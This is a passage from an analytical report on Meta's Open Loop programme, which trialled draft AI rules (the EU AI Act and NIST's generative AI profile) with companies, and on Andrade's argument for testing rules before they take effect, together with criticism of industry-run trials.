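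The final Act goes further on suppliers. Article 25 requires a company that supplies components for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help it will give the provider. Most free and open-source tools are exempt, so the framework company in the hiring case probably would be too. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which other firms can build into many products. These provisions address part of the problem that LearnerShape and others had described, though Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed a clearer division of responsibilities when Andrade and Zarra wrote their report.

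The simplified form for small firms comes closest to something the participants asked for, but it is an obvious request that legislators could have heard from many other small companies.

Open Loop had access to people who were writing the law. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, gave the opening speech at the programme's launch event. Eva Maydell, who led another committee's work on it, was among the partners and observers. Estonia and Malta also had votes as member states. Open Loop may well have had some influence, then. To show that it did, it would have to trace a change in the Act's text to its reports, for example through an amendment or a negotiator's account, but its web page cites neither.

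### Where the tested duties stand

Companies do not yet have to comply with most of the articles that Open Loop tested. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date applies to uses such as recruitment, and the second to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until these duties apply, nobody can properly compare what the companies expected in 2022 with what compliance involves.

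The duties to notify people, which Open Loop studied in its report on notices, are now in Article 50 of the AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) invited comments from 8 May to 3 June. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Commission published the final guidelines on 20 July, which gave companies 13 days before the duties took effect.

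The sandboxes have also been slow to arrive. In May 2026, the deadline for member states to set them up had not yet passed. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that critics doubted how well they would work.

### The US programme on generative AI

Open Loop's first US programme began in November 2023, with Accenture as partner. It tested the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework helps organisations find, measure and manage the risks of AI. It is voluntary, so a company that finds it unclear can ignore it, whereas a provider of high-risk AI in Europe will have to work out what the Act means.

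The first phase ran from January to April 2024 with 40 companies, from AI start-ups to multinationals. According to Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*, it covered red-teaming and how to reduce the risks of synthetic content, two topics of particular interest to NIST. In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI system behave badly so that its developers can fix the weakness. Synthetic content is text, images, sound or video made by AI. The companies compared their current practices and discussed how the framework could help.

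The translation company RWS took part in confidential workshops that were to run until September 2024, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *RWS joins Open Loop programme*. The programme also had an expert group with members from outside business, including LGBT Tech, according to *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program* (Ithier, 2024). The same source shows that the first report was out by 21 June.

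In the second phase, companies studied and began to apply NIST's draft Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the framework for systems that produce text, images and other content. They wanted NIST to define who does what along the AI value chain, meaning the firms that build, adapt and use a system. They also wanted international standards to leave room for decisions based on how a company uses generative AI. The request for defined roles closely resembles the European finding about providers and users, even though the US text was voluntary. This suggests that the difficulty of dividing responsibilities comes at least partly from how companies build AI together, and that drafting one law better would not remove it.

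The public summary reports these requests but not the number of companies that made them. It gives only the topics of the first phase, with no findings, so it is much less informative than the 2022 report on the EU draft.

There is little sign that NIST used the results. The agency asked for comments on the draft profile in April 2024 and published the final version that July. Open Loop's report on the profile came out in November, too late to affect that version. Open Loop's first report could have reached NIST in time, and Meta could have passed on lessons before November. NIST (2024) lists comments on the draft from Meta and Credo AI, but no separate submission from Open Loop.

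NIST knew about the programme. Taja Naidoo, a senior policy manager at Meta, appeared in a session on generative AI risks at NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium* in September 2024. Her biography for the event describes the programme as an effort to give NIST practical recommendations. These may yet affect later editions of the guidance, but Open Loop's summary does not mention any change that NIST made in response.

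Andrade's role in the US work is uncertain. According to IE Law School, he left Meta in 2023 but led Open Loop until 2024, so he was in charge when the US programme began and perhaps during part of the first phase. Open Loop's summary does not name him, and Naidoo was leading Meta's work on Open Loop by September 2024. The US findings are therefore better attributed to Open Loop than to him, unlike those of the 2022 report on the EU draft, which he co-wrote.

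## Why does Andrade want AI rules tested first, and can a company run the test fairly?

Andrade's case for testing rules starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Governments can still steer a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change because people and institutions depend on it. Andrade and colleagues use the internet as an example in the first chapter of the Demos Helsinki study, from December 2022. The internet began as an American defence project and opened up access to information, but even twenty years ago governments did not foresee the trouble that disinformation would cause.

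They add that the effects of a law on a new technology are just as hard to foresee. Together with the 2022 report on the EU AI Act, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can fully predict what a new technology will do, or what a law about it will do.
2. Legislatures debate laws and consult on them, but seldom try them out.
3. Bad laws are expensive. Andrade and Zarra count the costs of compliance and enforcement, lost opportunities and infringements of human rights.
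4. A small trial can find some of the faults while legislators can still change the text.
5. Trials should therefore be a normal part of lawmaking, both before a law takes effect and afterwards.

The argument works well for faults in the wording. Open Loop learned in only three weeks that a duty to illustrate their product's external features puzzled software makers. The argument works less well for surprises in the technology, because companies can only try a rule on products they know about. The AI Act test ended in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not cover the final Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. De Andrade and colleagues' answer is to keep testing. They describe experimental governance as a loop in which governments set provisional goals, learn from the results and revise.

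### What earlier policy experiments achieved

De Andrade and colleagues look for support in a century of policy experiments, but the record is mixed. Some legislators have built a trial into a law with a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date. In 2007 the EU capped the price of mobile roaming until 2010. By 2009 the cap had done too little, so legislators tightened it and extended it to 2012, and in 2015 they decided to abolish roaming charges within the EU. In the United States, thirty-six states adopted sunset clauses between 1976 and 1982, but critics complained that politicians tended to renew policies regardless of the review results.

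Other governments have measured a policy's effects by comparing people who received it with people who did not. In England, nurses or midwives visited young first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child's second birthday. The programme spread across the country, but a 2016 evaluation found little improvement over existing care.

De Andrade and colleagues put policy prototyping in a separate family, experimental design, along with policy labs and prize competitions. These methods mainly help governments come up with policies and draft them. That fairly describes what Open Loop does well, but it also suggests a limit. Researchers needed a comparison to show that the nurses' visits made little difference, and Open Loop's trials didn't include one.

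They also concede that design work takes much time and engagement, and that governments have mostly confined it to special units. A proper trial may therefore take more work than the argument suggests, though it is still likely to take much less than years of enforcing a bad rule.

### Combining law, guidance and cooperation

De Andrade and colleagues conclude from this history that governments should anticipate problems instead of reacting to them, include the people a technology affects, and use experiments throughout the policy process instead of in isolated projects. In the second chapter, from April 2023, they recommend "comprehensive policy portfolios" over single tools.

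One of their cases is Rwanda, where the government wanted the American start-up Zipline to fly blood to remote areas by drone, but complicated aviation rules stood in the way. From 2018 the aviation authority worked with the health ministry, a drone advisory council and the World Economic Forum on new rules that set safety objectives and let operators choose how to meet them. Blood deliveries eventually reached 95% of the country.

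This is a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets the duties, and industry and regulators work out the details together. But de Andrade and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in Rwanda explicitly used experimentation as a method, so the case supports cooperation more than testing.

Andrade and Zarra apply similar thinking to the AI Act. They would keep its duties on risk, data and documentation, but want secondary legislation, or soft law such as guidance and standards, to supply the detail. A trial could help decide what belongs in the Act and what belongs in these other texts. A term that nearly all the firms read the same way can stay in the law as it is, but one they read in ten ways needs a definition or worked examples. Regulators can also update guidance faster than legislators can amend an Act, although guidance is not binding.

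The study also drew on a meeting of 28 experts, who said that uneven technical expertise, fear of failure in public institutions, and unclear accountability hold experiments back.

International organisations give similar advice. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* (2025) recommends that governments keep learning from their rules and adapting them. UN DESA, the United Nations' department of economic and social affairs, quotes Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2025), who warn that "experimentation alone is insufficient" and want regulators to learn from other countries' experiments too. Open Loop's results support this advice. Companies in both Europe and the United States had trouble dividing duties between the firms that build AI together, and a regulator elsewhere could probably learn this from the reports.

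### Andrade's views since leaving Meta

Andrade still argues for experiments, and in his recent work he gives more attention to regulatory sandboxes. According to IE Law School's *The IE–ECIJA Digital Law Observatory concludes the academic year*, he spoke there as Meta's former AI policy director in favour of "agile, experimental, and adaptive governance models" such as AI sandboxes. He also discussed deepfakes and the use of biometric data, returning to personal identity, the subject of his doctorate.

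Andrade contributed to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), which lists him as a consultant. In a statement on the Initiative's website about sandboxes for cross-border data, he writes of an "untapped potential for policy experimentation". That page still lists him as Open Loop's global lead, so he may have written the statement before he left the programme.

Governments have been moving toward this kind of testing. The OECD reports that by February 2025 the Datasphere Initiative had identified more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology around the world.

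### Can Meta fairly test rules that would bind it?

Published criticism that names Open Loop is hard to find. Most of the objections come from general writing about corporate influence and self-assessment, or follow from how Open Loop set up its trials.

The most obvious problem is that Meta, the sponsor, has to obey many of the rules that Open Loop tests, and also lobbies on them. Andrade led the AI Act test and, according to IE Law School, also played a key role in Meta's strategy on the same law. Facebook was open about its purpose, and wrote at the launch that it hoped Open Loop would "help shape and inform public policies".

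A sponsor can influence the outcome without falsifying anything, because it helps choose which text to test, which questions to ask and which findings to publicise. The mock law in the first European trial was based on Facebook's own proposal. In Britain, Open Loop tested the competition regulator's principles for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of the kind Meta develops.

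The publicity for the AI Act test was selective. A busy legislator would probably read the summary that Andrade and Zarra wrote for Meta's website in March 2023 rather than the full report. The summary includes the complaints about unrealistic data rules and red tape, but leaves out the participants' inattention to harm to people and the call for enough qualified staff to check companies' documentation. It also credits the recommendations to "European businesses", though Andrade and Zarra present them in the full report as their own tentative conclusions.

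There are good replies to this objection. Two governments helped design the AI Act programme, and its partners and observers included academics, a British data protection official and a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Andrade and Zarra published their questions, many of the response figures and the main limitations, so readers can compare the report with the summary. Meta also gains nothing obvious from a finding that companies overlook harm to people, or from a call for better-staffed regulators.

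So Meta probably did not dictate the results. But two people who worked for Meta, not the public partners, wrote the 2022 report, and outsiders cannot tell which questions the organisers decided not to ask. The test would be fairer if a public partner chose the questions and published all the answers, even if Meta still paid.

Some campaigners would probably reject even that arrangement. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* calls for a "zero-trust" policy agenda for AI, as part of a plan to curb the industry's power. Such an agenda is hard to reconcile with letting an AI company organise tests of the law.

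### Who takes part, and who is missing

Most companies in the AI Act test joined by personal invitation, and all took part voluntarily. Volunteers are likely to be more interested in regulation than other companies, and perhaps better prepared for it. If even they misunderstand a rule, others probably will too, so this selection does little to weaken findings about confusion. It weakens positive findings more, because a company that never thinks about compliance may find a rule very hard to follow even when most volunteers call it feasible.

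The absence of the people affected by AI is more serious. A job applicant might see that a notice about automated hiring comes too late to be useful, but the employer has little reason to look for that problem. De Andrade and colleagues warn in their 2022 chapter that public or private elites can exclude less powerful people from an experiment or cherry-pick its results. The think tank Demos Helsinki also notes, in *New project in collaboration with Open Loop*, that marginalised communities often feel the harms of technology more deeply.

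Their chapter also gives an example of what the missing people can add. In Ryedale, an English district that floods regularly, scientists worked with residents on a flood model and arrived at a different forecast and a different remedy.

Open Loop can reply that no single exercise has to include everyone. Its plan for the AI Act programme listed civil society and end users among the groups involved, and included a later survey on how AI systems should inform the people who deal with them. This is only a partial answer, because the duties on risk, data and human oversight also exist to protect these people, and only companies answered the questions about those duties.

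### A trial without penalties

Nobody could fine a company for what it did in an Open Loop trial, so participants could admit confusion or ignorance without fear. A regulator also doesn't need penalties to find out that a word is unclear.

Companies may behave differently in a trial than they would if their answers had consequences. Suppose 20 companies in a trial have to decide whether their product is high-risk, and 15 say yes. If saying yes meant months of paperwork, perhaps only eight would. A legislator who relied on the trial would expect nearly twice as many companies to accept the duties as actually would.

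Open Loop's first mock law let companies assess themselves, and rules of this kind face a related objection. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an assessment creates accountability only if an outside body can judge it and demand changes. Without such a body, a company may come to decide for itself what counts as harm, or treat the assessment as a formality.

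One of their examples is Facebook, which in 2018 had a consulting firm assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict there that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessment listed effects on rights such as security and privacy, but Metcalf and colleagues point out that it did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook published the document, which is unusual, and removed accounts linked to the army, including the commander-in-chief's. But no outside body used the assessment to hold the company to account.

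Open Loop's mock law was stricter than this, since a company had to consult the regulator about any high risk it could not reduce. But the company first decided whether such a risk remained, and if it wrongly decided there was none, the regulator might not find out until someone complained. Metcalf and colleagues do accept that self-study is better than no study.

### Measuring protection

Open Loop aims to test a rule's clarity, cost and effects on different groups, but its European and Singapore reports cover clarity and feasibility in the most detail.

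Sandboxes have a similar problem. The Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* cites a British sandbox as evidence that sandboxes work. Its firms raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. These figures measure benefits to the firms, but not whether customers were any safer.

Metcalf and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of measuring harm with an example from environmental law. An assessor can measure pollutants in a river, but the harm is the illness of people who drink from it. Officials have permitted levels of lead that turned out to damage children. Clarity is a similarly indirect measure of whether an AI rule protects anyone.

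Whether companies understand a rule is still worth measuring, because they are unlikely to follow one they can't understand. Protection is best measured once a law is in force. De Andrade and colleagues cite a study of a 1988 California law that raised tobacco taxes. Researchers compared smoking there with an estimate of what it would have been without the law, and found that it was lower by 26 packs per person by 2000. A trial lasting a few weeks could not have produced that figure. A legislator who wants both kinds of evidence could test the wording first and then require an evaluation after a few years.

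### When a regulator runs the trial

A public body can check a test against its own past decisions, as the US Food and Drug Administration did in its pilot for medical software. The agency tried its new way of assessing developers partly on applications it had already reviewed and partly on new products that companies submitted voluntarily. Open Loop had no record of past decisions to check its participants' answers against.

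The agency also had no product of its own to sell, although a regulator may favour a scheme that reduces its workload. But the companies were still volunteers, and the account by de Andrade and colleagues mentions no patients among the participants. The agency was also constrained by its legal powers, as a trial of a mock law would not be. Having a public agency run the test therefore addresses the sponsor's conflict of interest much better than it addresses the selection of companies or the absence of some groups.

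Europe also had a public alternative. In June 2022, the month Open Loop's AI Act test began, the European Commission and Spain started a pilot sandbox meant to improve the Act using the experience of companies and regulators.

### Meta's recent position on EU rules

Meta has become openly critical of European regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Unmasking Big Tech's AI Policy Playbook* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *The Economist* that "overly complex" rules put Europe's chance to benefit from AI at risk. The article, which is hostile to Meta, argues that a complex technology needs complex rules and that the company's talk of open-source AI hides a concentration of power. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses AI companies more broadly of calling themselves pro-regulation in 2023 and then changing their position when the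 political mood shifted, though its example is OpenAI, not Meta.

From June to September 2025, Open Loop held workshops in six European cities on how to simplify the EU's digital rules, especially where the AI Act overlaps with data protection law. More than 120 business leaders, lawyers, AI developers and governance experts took part. Open Loop concluded that the problems lie in the laws, in the institutions that apply them and in a regulatory culture that discourages innovation. It called current efforts to simplify the rules, including the Commission's Digital Omnibus, "necessary but insufficient".

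Some of this may be right, since companies do face overlapping laws. But the workshops were not policy prototyping, because nobody applied a rule and recorded what happened. The organisers also started with simplification as the goal, so it is unsurprising that participants asked for more of it. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what, so readers cannot tell which proposals came from companies with a stake in them.

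Andrade had left both Meta and Open Loop by then, and these conclusions should not count as his. In the sandboxes he now promotes, a regulator would supervise the trial.
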